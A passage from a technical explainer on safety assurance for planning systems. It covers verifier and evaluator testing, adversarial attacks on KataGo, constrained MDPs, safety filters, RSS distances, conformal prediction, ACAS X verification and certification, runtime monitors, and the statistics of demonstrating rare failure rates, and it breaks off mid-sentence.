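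Choosing the highest-scoring answer carries the risk described earlier for plans. As the number of candidates N grows, the accuracy of this choice approaches the accuracy of answers with the highest possible scores. Selecting by one combined score gave the right answer for 86 to 93 percent of MATH-500 questions, well above selection by judges. On GPQA, the same method was right on about 43 percent of questions, worse than a single judge call.

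A verifier can also become less reliable as the model generating the answers improves. Across 17 models on a set of programming problems, the share of wrong programs that passed the basic tests rose from 1.5 percent for the weakest model to 31 percent for GPT-4o. Stroebl and co-authors had reported this pattern in 2024. Iyengar found a similar effect for verifiers that give scores, but it disappeared when he reset the passing score for each model.

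Some methods score partial answers, much as a planner scores leaves, and small errors in these scores can build up over many steps. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) shows that a sampling method that can undo earlier steps reduces this build-up. The guarantee assumes that the scores already approximate the true values reasonably well, and the paper leaves open when ordinary training achieves that.

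### Testing the evaluator and the search together

Running the planner at several search budgets, including the one it will have when deployed, can help identify why it fails. A failure that disappears as the budget grows was probably caused by too little search, while one that persists is more likely due to the evaluator or the model. For game programs, Tseng and colleagues suggest measuring how quickly extra search improves a program's results against a fixed copy of itself, then using that as a baseline for its improvement against an attacker. None of their defended programs did well by this standard against the strongest attackers.

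Engineers also need to check that the evaluator is calibrated, meaning that situations it rates 99 percent safe turn out well about 99 percent of the time. As with a test of the model, the test states should come from the planner's own search, but they should also come from games against attackers. In 250 games against the early-passing attack, KataGo's network gave KataGo a chance of winning above 99.5 percent after its last move, but KataGo won only 1.2 percent of the games.

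A single average over all states can mislead as well. When Iyengar pooled the judges' error rates across GPQA questions, the formula predicted a gain of 10.0 points from nine judge calls with 64 candidates, about twice the real gain. Pooling hid how the judges' accuracy varied with question difficulty. For a driving planner, avoiding this problem would mean checking calibration separately for quiet roads and crowded junctions.

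Finally, the opponent in the test has to adapt to the system being tested. The May 2023 version of KataGo would have passed a test that used only a fixed set of old attacks, but a retrained attacker defeated it. Testers should restart the attack from several points in the attacker's training, since the attacker that made KataGo give away stones came from an earlier stage of training than most of the ring attackers. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes an automated search for such failures that needs fewer resources and does not require training an attacker.

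A failed attack is limited evidence of safety. The original ring attacker made little progress for several hundred GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor) before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against KataGo with a large search budget. A tester who stopped just before then would have reported that KataGo was hard to beat. Test reports should therefore include how much computation an unsuccessful attack used, along with its win rate.

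## Can safety be proved where the best action cannot?

A planner can avoid causing a crash even when it chooses a poor action because its search was too short, its model was wrong or an opponent exploited a flaw in its evaluator. At the junction, a car that waits does not pull out into the other car, whatever the chance p that the other driver fails to yield. This can be proved without estimating p or requiring a minimum number of iterations. Safety is therefore often provable where the best action is not, but the protection depends on what the guarantee still permits. Four common kinds of guarantee differ widely in what they permit: a limit on average harm, a filter that blocks actions, a rule about distance, and a prediction with a known error rate.

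### Limits on average harm

A constrained MDP is an MDP with a second running total. Besides its reward R, each step has a cost C, for example 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The planner looks for the policy π that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t C(s_t,a_t)\right]\le d.$$

The designer no longer has to decide how many successful crossings are worth one collision, and sets the limit d instead.

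However, the limit applies to an average. Suppose p is 0.002, going earns 1 and d is 0.001 collisions per visit to the junction. The best policy within the limit is to toss a coin and go half the time. This meets the limit exactly, but every crossing the car makes has a collision risk of 0.002.

Averaging over different junctions can hide a much larger risk at one of them. Suppose other drivers always yield at 999 junctions but fail to yield half the time at one more. A car that drives through all 1,000 without waiting averages 0.5 collisions per 1,000 crossings. That is within the limit, so the optimal policy is to drive through the last junction too, despite a 50% chance of a collision there.

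The planner also has to estimate the cost. A search that happens to sample no collisions estimates it as zero, which satisfies any limit.

### Blocking unsafe actions

A safety filter checks each action before the system carries it out. Engineers first work out a safe set of states. From each state in the set, at least one action is certain to keep the system in the set, whatever else happens within stated bounds. The filter allows only such actions. If the system starts in the set, it is still there after one step, and by the same reasoning after any number of steps.

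For example, a car that approaches a stop line at 10 m/s and can brake at 4 m/s² needs 10²/(2 × 4) = 12.5 m to stop, so the safe set at that speed is every position at least 12.5 m before the line. The filter checks ten times a second, and the car covers 1 m between checks. At 14 m the planner may keep the car's speed, because the car will still have 13 m left at the next check. At 13 m it may not, because the next check would come at 12 m, too close to stop. The filter brakes at 13 m, and the car stops half a metre before the line.

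The safety argument holds whatever action the planner proposes, even if the planner is a UCT search trapped in the D-chain or a network that overrates a position.

Engineers can also write the forbidden behaviour in temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events, such as "do not enter the junction until the other car has stopped or passed". Software turns the rule into a small state machine, combines it with the model of traffic and finds the situations from which the car can still obey the rule. The filter then blocks any action that would take the car out of those situations. Pozanco and colleagues' office workflow was a simple case, with only one forbidden combination.

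Requiring a proof of safety makes the car more cautious. If the model allows a driver who has slowed down to speed up again, no crossing in front of that driver is certain to be safe, so the filter makes the car wait. The filter lets the car go if the model assumes that every driver who slows will yield, but then the proof doesn't cover the rare driver who slows and does not yield, about 1 in 1,800 of the drivers who slowed in the earlier example. The set is also hard to compute, because a grid with 100 points for each of six variables has a trillion cells.

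### A safe following distance

For some situations a formula can replace the grid. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a company that makes driving systems, proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, explains that RSS is more about breaking safety down into checkable conditions than about how to drive. A mathematical theorem guarantees that a car that obeys the rules avoids collisions, provided the theorem's assumptions hold.

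The best-known rule sets the distance to the car in front. The worst case is that the lead car brakes as hard as it can while the rear car, before it responds, is still speeding up. Let v_r and v_f be the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ the response time and a the rear car's greatest acceleration during it. During the response the rear car covers v_rρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + aρ. It then brakes at b_min or more, which takes at most (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min). The lead car brakes at b_max or less, so it covers at least v_f²/(2b_max). The safe distance is the difference:

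$$d = v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

When both cars start at the same speed and the lead car can brake harder, the rear car is never the slower one in this worst case. The gap therefore shrinks until both have stopped, and it is enough to compare the stopping points. (If the formula gives a negative number, the safe distance is zero.)

In this example, both cars are travelling at 20 m/s. The rear car takes 1 s to respond, accelerates at 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². The required distance is then 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m. The table shows what happens if the rear car keeps that distance but one assumption is wrong.

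| What is different | Distance needed | Speed at impact from 56.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.5 m | No collision |
| Own brakes achieve only 3 m/s² | 76.7 m | 11 m/s |
| Response takes 2 s | 91 m | 17 m/s |
| Lead car hits something and stops dead | 81.5 m | 14 m/s |

In the second row, which could describe a wet road, the car hits a stationary vehicle at about 40 km/h. The theorem remains true, but it covers only cars that can brake at 4 m/s².

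*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a computer-checked proof of RSS for cars travelling in the same lane. The researchers modelled the rules and the cars' motion in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous movement with discrete decisions, and proved that no collision occurs. They then translated the model into Python in a way that keeps the proof valid for the code. The translation is also useful before a proof exists, because a crash in a simulation of the code is a counterexample to the model.

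### Predictions with a chosen error rate

Safe distances and safe sets need bounds on quantities such as sensor error or another car's movement. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that obtains such bounds from data without assuming a particular distribution. Suppose engineers record 199 episodes of driving and note the largest error, in metres, that the car's prediction of other vehicles makes in each one. They sort the 199 errors and take the 190th smallest as a radius. If the next episode comes from the same source as the recorded ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. It therefore falls within the radius with probability of at least 190/200, or 95 percent. In general, for n episodes and an allowed miss rate α, the method takes the error at position

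$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up.

At 95 percent coverage per episode, about 50 episodes in 1,000 contain a prediction error larger than the radius. Such an error need not cause a crash, because the other vehicle may have strayed in a harmless direction, but the guarantee does not limit how large the error can be. The figure of 50 is an average over possible calibration sets, and a particular set of 199 episodes could easily give 35 or 65.

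Allowing fewer misses requires more data. For position k to exist in the list of recorded errors, there must be at least 1/α − 1 episodes, where α is the allowed miss rate. One miss in 1,000 requires at least 999 episodes, and one in a million requires at least 999,999. With only the minimum number of episodes, the radius is the largest recorded error.

If the 95 percent held for each prediction separately rather than for the whole episode, and an episode contained 100 independent predictions, only about 0.6 percent of episodes would have no miss. Coverage can also be 95 percent overall but much lower in some kinds of weather. A set that covers every episode on dry roads but only half of those in rain reaches 95 percent if rain makes up a tenth of the episodes.

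The guarantee holds only while new episodes resemble the calibration data. If a tenth of new episodes involve something the data lacked, such as snow, and the set misses in all of them, misses rise from 50 to 145 per 1,000. A planner can also cause such a change, because other drivers may react differently to a car that edges forward than to the human drivers in the records. Engineers therefore have to recalibrate after they change the planner.

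### ACAS X, a planner computed in advance

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), carried on airliners, combines planning under uncertainty with most of these kinds of evidence. It advises pilots in roughly the last minute before a possible collision, after flight planning and air traffic control have failed to keep two aircraft apart. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), a review partly by the developers of ACAS X, describes how it works. ACAS X's predecessor, TCAS, follows hand-written rules that project both aircraft along straight lines and give an advisory if they will pass too close. As traffic grew, TCAS gave more unnecessary alerts, and small changes to its rules had effects that were hard to predict.

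ACAS X treats the encounter as an MDP. In ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, the state consists of the height difference between the aircraft, their two vertical speeds, the previous advisory, and the time until they lose horizontal separation. The actions are to give an advisory, such as "climb" or "level off", or to give none. In the model, the other aircraft accelerates up or down at random, and the pilot responds after a random delay. A collision carries a large penalty, and issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory carries a smaller one.

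Dynamic programming solves this model backwards from the moment when horizontal separation runs out, where the penalty for each height difference is known. One step earlier, the program works out the average penalty of each action over the possible next states and keeps the best action, then repeats this for the step before. It stores the results in a table, and the computer on the aircraft only looks them up. ACAS X is therefore a planner, but it does no tree search in flight, so sampling error and slow convergence do not arise. Dividing continuous heights and speeds into a grid does introduce some error.

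In flight, the system does not know the exact state, so it holds a belief as a set of weighted samples. It chooses the action with the largest

$$\sum_s b(s)\,Q(s,a).$$

This is QMDP, the shortcut that overvalued delaying at the junction. ACAS X also adds penalties during the lookup, for example to discourage descents close to the ground. The advice is therefore not exactly optimal, even in the model.

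The best action depends on the penalties chosen. With the textbook penalties given earlier, 1 for a collision and 0.01 for a change of advice, changing the advice is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of collision by more than one percentage point. The real system's developers tuned its behaviour over 15 months, alternating between running simulations and adjusting the logic.

### What the hybrid-system proofs found

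The table minimises average cost, which leaves open whether a given piece of advice can lead to a collision. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, worked out in which positions ACAS X's advice is safe under precise assumptions. They used a hybrid system, a model that combines continuous flight with separate decisions. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) restates their theorem in this form:

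$$(\mathit{init}\wedge L)\rightarrow\big[\big((\mathit{advisory};\,?L\,\cup\,\mathit{skip});\,\mathit{acc};\,\mathit{motion}\big)^{*}\big]\,\mathit{nocol}$$

L is the condition that the current advisory is safe to follow from the current position without further advice. The part in square brackets describes a loop in which the system either issues a new advisory that passes the test L or keeps the old one, the pilot sets an acceleration, and the aircraft move. According to the theorem, if L holds at the start, the aircraft will not collide however many times the loop repeats.

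A simplified calculation shows what L involves. Two aircraft fly level at the same height, and one receives advice to climb. Its pilot waits 5 seconds, accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity and then climbs at 1,500 feet per minute. Gaining 100 feet takes about 10.6 seconds, so the advice has to come at least that far ahead, or 13.6 seconds ahead if the pilot waits 8 seconds. If the other aircraft starts the same climb at the same moment, they gain no vertical separation. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) points out that models in the style of this theorem describe a single decision-maker. It treats the encounter as a game instead, because two well-meaning pilots can still choose conflicting manoeuvres.

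The theorem covers a system only if all its advisories pass the test L, so someone still has to check the advice in the real table against L. Jeannin and colleagues did this for the then-current version in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*. They found cases where the table's advice conflicted with L and could end in a collision even if the pilot responded as assumed. Such a conflict may be a defect, or it may be a deliberate trade-off, because a planner that minimises average cost allows a small risk of collision in return for fewer alerts. The proof identifies the conflicts, but engineers have to decide which kind each one is.

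The development team also used simulation to look for failures. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes using reinforcement learning to search for the most likely ways prototypes of ACAS X could let aircraft come dangerously close. The search covered encounters involving two or three aircraft, and cases that ACAS X handled worse than TCAS. The researchers gave their results to the developers.

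### Risk ratios and the encounters behind them

Regulators judge these systems mainly by the risk ratio, which is the rate of near mid-air collisions with the system divided by the rate without it. A near mid-air collision is when two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Katz and colleagues put the chance that such an event is an actual collision at less than one in ten.

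To estimate the ratio, testers need realistic encounters. An encounter model is a probability distribution over how aircraft behave near each other, which researchers fit to radar records. The US models used with ACAS X draw on nine months of radar tracks from much of the continental United States. For Europe, EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) describes a model built from over 12 million flight hours. EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic management, simulated encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours, with these results:

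| Measure | TCAS II version 7.1 | ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio, all encounters | About 4.9% | 3.7% to 4.2% |
| Risk ratio when both aircraft have a system | Under 0.2% | Under 0.2% |
| Advisories in a sample of real radar encounters | 1,624 | 638 |
| Very close radar encounters without corrective advice, out of 86 | 2 | 13 |

ACAS Xa was safer overall than TCAS and gave far fewer alerts, but it missed a target that at least 95 percent of very close encounters should trigger corrective advice. The international working groups accepted this in exchange for fewer alerts and lower collision risk. When both aircraft had a collision avoidance system and flew between 5,000 and 13,500 feet, ACAS Xa was significantly less safe than TCAS, although both were very effective. EUROCONTROL traced the difference to encounters in which one aircraft follows another in a climb or descent and ACAS Xa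 instructs the follower to level off after passing through the other's altitude.

The encounters in the thirty billion hours of simulation all come from a model fitted to 12 million hours, and only 22,876 recorded encounters were close enough to contribute to the safety version. More simulation reduces the sampling error but does not correct errors in the model, as with search at the junction. Katz and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that TCAS cuts the risk by a factor of about 62 when both aircraft have it and both pilots respond. EUROCONTROL's figure of under 0.2 percent implies a factor of more than 500. The TCAS logic is broadly the same in both cases, so most of the gap probably comes from different encounters and assumptions.

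The largest assumption in the main simulations is that pilots respond as described above, with a delay of 5 seconds. According to The Air Current, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has said that 65 percent of pilots comply with advisories to climb and 70 percent with advisories to descend, with lower compliance near the ground. EUROCONTROL's figures give a risk ratio of about 10 percent against an aircraft without any system if the pilot complies. If 35 percent of pilots ignored the advice and their risk stayed the same as without it, the ratio would be about 40 percent. That is probably too pessimistic, since pilots may ignore advice mostly when they can see that the other aircraft is no threat. In EUROCONTROL's simulations of encounters where both aircraft had a system but one pilot did not respond, ACAS Xa reduced the remaining risk by up to 47 percent compared with TCAS, a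 larger reduction than when everyone complies.

### From standard to cockpit

The approval relied on flight tests as well as simulation. Katz and colleagues report two major flight tests with 279 scripted encounters, followed by nine months of flights across the United States, which led to changes in the traffic alerts and in the tracking of other aircraft. RTCA and EUROCAE, the American and European standards bodies, finished the joint standard for ACAS Xa in 2018. EUROCAE's *ED-256 Ch. 1 "MOPS for ACAS Xa with ACAS Xo functionality"* (2019) announced a revision to correct problems that came up in the first implementations.

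The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, added ACAS Xa to its standards in November 2022. ICAO describes ACAS Xa as an alternative to TCAS version 7.1 that works alongside it. FlightGlobal reports that since 10 March 2025, European law has accepted either system on aircraft that carry more than 19 passengers or weigh more than 5.7 tonnes.

ACAS Xa is in service in 2026. In *ACAS X Is Already in the Cockpit*, Bianco writes that it is replacing TCAS as airlines renew their electronics, and that the versions on board compress the table with neural networks. But Katz and colleagues describe ACAS Xa's logic as a numeric table, and the compression as something recent research has explored.

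The simulated improvement cannot yet be confirmed from service records. Jet transports fly about 75 million hours a year and have about one mid-air collision per 650 million hours, or one every eight or nine years worldwide. A 20 percent reduction in that rate would take many decades to detect.

The most recent of these collisions, between a regional jet and an army helicopter near Washington in January 2025, killed 67 people. Katz and colleagues note that TCAS performed as intended, which shows how little a correct system can do outside its scope. TCAS does not advise pilots to climb or descend when they are very close to the ground, as these aircraft were. A version for helicopters, ACAS Xr, is not yet available. A bill described by the House Transportation Committee (2026) would require a finished standard by 31 December 2026, and then a rule that certain civil helicopters carry the system.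 *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill* (Ryan, 2026) reported in late July that the House and Senate had not yet reconciled their competing measures.

### Monitors and fallbacks

Every proof in this field has the form "if these conditions hold, no collision occurs". A runtime monitor is a program that checks the conditions while the system operates. When a condition fails, a fallback controller takes over. The fallback is usually much simpler than the planner and might only brake in a straight line. Engineers can then concentrate their proofs on the monitor and the fallback, however complicated the planner is.

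The switch has to come while the fallback can still succeed. If the monitor adds half a second to the response time in the following-distance example, the safe distance grows from 56.5 m to 73.4 m. Some conditions are also hard to check in time. The monitors in *Slow Down, Move Over* measure how well the motion of a simulated car agrees with the formal model. A real monitor could compare the car's requested braking with its actual braking, but it could not detect that the brakes reach only 3 m/s² until the car was already braking.

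Perception is the largest gap. The filter, the distance rule and the monitor all rely on sensor measurements, so if the sensors miss the lead car, all three treat the road as clear. Smaller errors matter too. If the lead car travels at 18 m/s but the sensors report 20, the distance rule gives a safe distance of 56.5 m when the true one is 61.3 m. The problem is easier for aircraft because most broadcast their altitude by transponder, but Bianco notes that ACAS X in airliners cannot detect an aircraft without one.

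Nobody has a formal definition of "a car" in terms of camera pixels, so there is no general theorem that a camera system detects cars. The practical substitute is to measure its errors. Conformal prediction might show that the distance error stays within 3 m in 95 percent of episodes, and the filter can then add 3 m to the safe distance. The whole guarantee now has a probability attached:

$$P(\text{collision})\le P(\text{sensing error too large})+P(\text{own brakes too weak})+P(\text{lead car brakes too hard})+P(\text{other fault})$$

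"Other fault" covers slow responses, software errors and hardware failures, and "collision" means hitting the car in front. The theorem rules out any other cause. But the first term alone is 0.05, so the bound is at least 5 percent even if the proof is correct. The true rate is probably much lower, because most sensing errors happen when the lead car is not braking hard, but data are needed to show this.

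The fallback also depends on assumptions. Stopping behind another car is safe only if the vehicles behind also keep their distance. Stopping halfway across the junction puts the car in the path of traffic, so the definition of the safe set has to require a car that enters the junction to finish crossing. The fallback may also depend on the same brakes, power supply and sensors as the planner, in which case a single fault can disable both.

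Aviation relies on pilots to follow the system's advice, and that has failed too. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after the pilots of one followed air traffic control when TCAS had advised the opposite. Pilots are now told to follow TCAS over air traffic control, but unnecessary alerts make them trust it less.

How often the monitor intervenes therefore affects safety as well as comfort. If a fallback fails once in 10,000 activations and the monitor triggers it once every 100 hours, it fails about once in a million hours. If false alarms increase activations to once every 10 hours, it fails about once in 100,000 hours, even though the planner and the fallback are unchanged.

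## How much testing shows that failures are rare enough?

Figures such as one fallback failure in 10,000 activations have to come from tests, as do the probabilities of sensing errors and weak brakes used in the bound on collisions. A system that never fails in testing may still fail too rarely for the test to catch. The longer a test runs without a failure, the lower the failure rates it can rule out.

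### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below p, testers choose n so that a system with a rate of p or more would get through at most 5 percent of the time:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

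The approximation works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, and ln 0.05 is about −3.

At the junction, going is worthwhile only if the chance of a collision is below 1 in 1,001. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 crossings without a collision, or about 4,750 if the test allows one. The second figure comes from assuming that the chance is exactly 1 in 1,001, so that n crossings produce m = n/1,001 collisions on average. The chance of seeing at most one collision is then about e^(−m)(1 + m), which falls to 0.05 when m is 4.74. Only crossings in which the car pulls out in front of another car count, because a car that waits cannot have this kind of collision.

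A car that is safe enough can still fail the test:

| True collision rate | Passes with no collision in 3,000 crossings | Passes with at most one in 4,750 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,001 | 5% | 5% |
| Half of that | 22% | 31% |
| A tenth of that | 74% | 92% |

Testers have to choose the number of crossings and the number of collisions allowed before they start. Suppose they plan 3,000 crossings, see one collision, and then extend the test to 4,750 in the hope of seeing no more. A car with a collision rate exactly at the limit passes this two-stage test 7.6 percent of the time, which is more than the 5 percent allowed for 95 percent confidence.

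The confidence level describes how hard it is for a bad car to pass the test. It is not the probability that a car that passed is safe, which also depends on how likely it was, before the test, that the car was safe. The rule also assumes that the trials resemble future use.

### 275 million miles

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied this rule to self-driving cars. They wrote the report for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive

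$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-1.09\times10^{-8})}\approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by then. At the 2015 rate of 1.12 deaths per 100 million miles, which RAND gives in a later publication, the requirement would be about 267 million miles.

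This is a lower limit, because it assumes that nobody dies during the test. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far the fleet would have to drive to measure its death rate to within 20 percent. After x deaths, the relative error at 95 percent confidence is about 1.96/√x, so an error of 20 percent requires 96 deaths. If the cars were as safe as human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet, and safer cars would take even longer.

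Less serious events are easier to test for because they happen more often. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the zero-failure rule requires about 4 million miles without an injury. But a low injury rate supports a claim about deaths only if injuries and deaths occur in the same proportion as they do with human drivers. A car that avoids most low-speed collisions but sometimes fails to detect a pedestrian at night would have a different proportion.

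### Rates that no test can reach

Aviation has stricter targets than road traffic, and its engineers met this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so testers running one copy would wait 1.14 million years, on average, for a single failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait to 114 years, but one failure is too few for a reliable estimate.

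Accelerated testing helps only if the system makes decisions slowly in use. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system takes one input a day and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. For a flight controller with ten inputs a second, the expected time stays above a million years. A driving planner that updates its plan several times a second is much closer to the flight controller.

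Fixing failures as they appear does not solve the problem either. Butler and Finelli extrapolated data from an experiment in which the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed bugs. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows the same diminishing returns in tests of a command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, the estimated mean time to failure rose 3.6-fold, while total testing time rose nearly 12-fold. Testers tend to find the bugs that cause frequent failures first. The remaining bugs take longer to find, and fixing them reduces the failure rate less.

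Littlewood and Strigini also calculate what a failure-free test implies about the future. Suppose that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate λ, and that an observer starts by treating all rates as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of another t hours without one is

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\; t_0e^{-\lambda t_0}\,d\lambda=\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing, and a 9 percent chance of running for another 10,000. Showing an even chance of a billion more failure-free hours would take a billion hours of observation without a failure.

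Aviation's target of one failure per billion hours is reasonable even though testers cannot verify it directly. Littlewood and Strigini note that at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10 percent chance of such a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. They suggest designing the rest of the system so that no single program needs such a low failure rate. British nuclear guidance at the time told assessors never to assume a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software.

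If a planner and its fallback each fail once in 1,000 dangerous situations, they fail together once in a million only if their failures are independent. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separate teams wrote versions of the same program. The versions failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are hard for every team. Similarly, fog is hard for both the planner and its fallback.

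According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the functional-safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but states that demonstrating extremely low failure rates this way is very difficult.

### What earlier evidence can replace

Kalra and Paddock's calculation leaves out what engineers know before the cars reach the road. Bayesian statistics can include that knowledge by starting from a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and updating it with the test results. But a prior chosen for convenience may contain assumptions that nobody can defend, and when a test has no failures, those assumptions can largely determine the conclusion.

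Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use a method called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a few beliefs, for example a probability θ that the failure rate is at or below some target ε. The method then considers every prior that agrees with those beliefs and reports the lowest confidence that any of them gives. With no failures in n miles, the worst prior puts probability θ on a rate of exactly ε and the rest just above p, the rate that the assessor wants to rule out. The confidence that the rate is at most p is then at least

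$$\frac{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n}}{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n}+(1-\theta)e^{-pn}},$$

and setting this to 0.95 gives

$$n=\frac{1}{p-\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{19(1-\theta)}{\theta}.$$

In their main example, p is the human death rate and ε is a hundredth of it. The rows for 10 and 90 percent match figures that Zhao and colleagues report, and the others follow from the formula:

| Prior confidence that the cars are 100 times safer than people | Miles without a death |
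|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

An assessor who starts with 50 percent confidence needs almost exactly as many test miles as Kalra and Paddock require. One who starts with 90 percent confidence needs a quarter as many, or 69 million, but this result depends heavily on the starting confidence. If the evidence before testing supported only 50 percent, confidence after 69 million miles would be 68 percent instead of 95 percent.

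Under the zero-failure rule, self-driving cars would need to travel about 27 billion miles without a death to give 90 percent confidence that their death rate is a hundred times below that of human drivers. Direct experience can hardly provide that much evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest relying on a simple safety subsystem that does not use machine learning, such as one that stops the car. Engineers could verify it by established methods, then estimate how often those methods have worked from the record of similar verified systems.

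A development method's track record is usually short. Littlewood and Strigini show that if an observer starts with no opinion about a method and sees it succeed n times out of n, they should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, that probability is 92 percent. However, each of the ten systems would need a long enough service history to show that it had met its target, and all of them would have to be similar to the new one.

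A proof can also raise the prior, but only for the failures it covers. The 90 percent has to cover the whole car, including its sensors, brakes and software.

A strong prior helps little once failures occur. Zhao and colleagues consider a fleet with 43 deaths whose owner wants to claim a death rate 20 percent below that of human drivers. Standard statistics require about 5 billion miles to support the claim, while their method requires 79 billion, even with 90 percent prior confidence that the cars meet their original target. Deaths at the claimed rate are strong evidence that the cars did not meet that target, so the prior gives little support to any weaker claim.

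The quality of the records matters too. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) gives the example of a safety monitor that makes 50,000 decisions, including two false alarms and two missed hazards. If the log gives only the total of four errors, an assessor has to allow for every possible split between the two types. Salako and Muhammad find that methods of using such logs that seem cautious can still lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

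### After a software update

The zero-failure rule assumes that the system stays the same throughout the test. Developers of driving systems change their software often, and miles driven by the old version may not count as evidence for the new one. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a faulty repair can make a program. Even a new leaf evaluator or a smaller search budget can change which actions a planner chooses.

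Suppose version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for 95 percent confidence under the strong prior. If the assessor is certain that version B is no worse, all those miles count toward B, which needs no further testing. Zhao and colleagues calculate that if the assessor is 99 percent certain, B needs about 19 million more miles without a death. At 80 percent certainty, B needs about 170 million, more than A needed.

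The seemingly paradoxical last figure arises because only miles driven by B can reduce the 20 percent chance that the update made the car worse. Driving A even further can eventually increase the number of miles that B needs, because an extremely good record suggests that A was exceptionally safe, which makes it more likely that B is the worse of the two.

A change of surroundings has a similar effect. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a car that has driven in a city in winter and will now drive there in summer. Difficult conditions make up 14 percent of winter scenarios and 9 percent of summer ones, and the assessor is 90 percent confident that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand winter scenarios without a failure are then worth about as much as 120 summer ones. If the car has also completed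 200 summer scenarios, the thousand winter ones raise confidence that failures are rare enough from 84.4 to 89.9 percent, and further winter driving adds little.

The size of a code change is a poor guide to how much of the earlier test evidence still applies. Changing one constant in the exploration bonus can alter every decision, while replacing a display may alter none. Developers can replay recorded situations through both versions and examine every case where the two versions choose differently. This can show where new testing should start, but it can miss situations that never arose with the old version.

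### Searching for failures in simulation

Simulators can run more trials than road tests can, and they can create dangerous situations without hurting anyone. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes methods that treat the finished system as a black box. The tester controls disturbances in its surroundings, such as sensor noise or another driver's behaviour, and checks whether the system violates a safety rule.

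Falsification looks for any sequence of disturbances that causes a failure. Random trials may take too long to find one, so the search uses a score that falls as the system gets closer to failing. For collisions, the score is often the smallest distance between the vehicles. At the junction, a run where the cars pass 1 metre apart scores lower than one where they pass 5 metres apart, so the search tries variations of the closer run next.

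Such a search may return a collision that would almost never happen, for instance with a driver who brakes, accelerates to twice the speed limit and then swerves at the car. Most-likely-failure search instead looks for the sequence x that maximises its probability p(x) among those that cause a failure. Adaptive stress testing, which the developers of ACAS X used, turns this search into an MDP. Its states are the states of the simulator, its actions are disturbances, and a typical reward is

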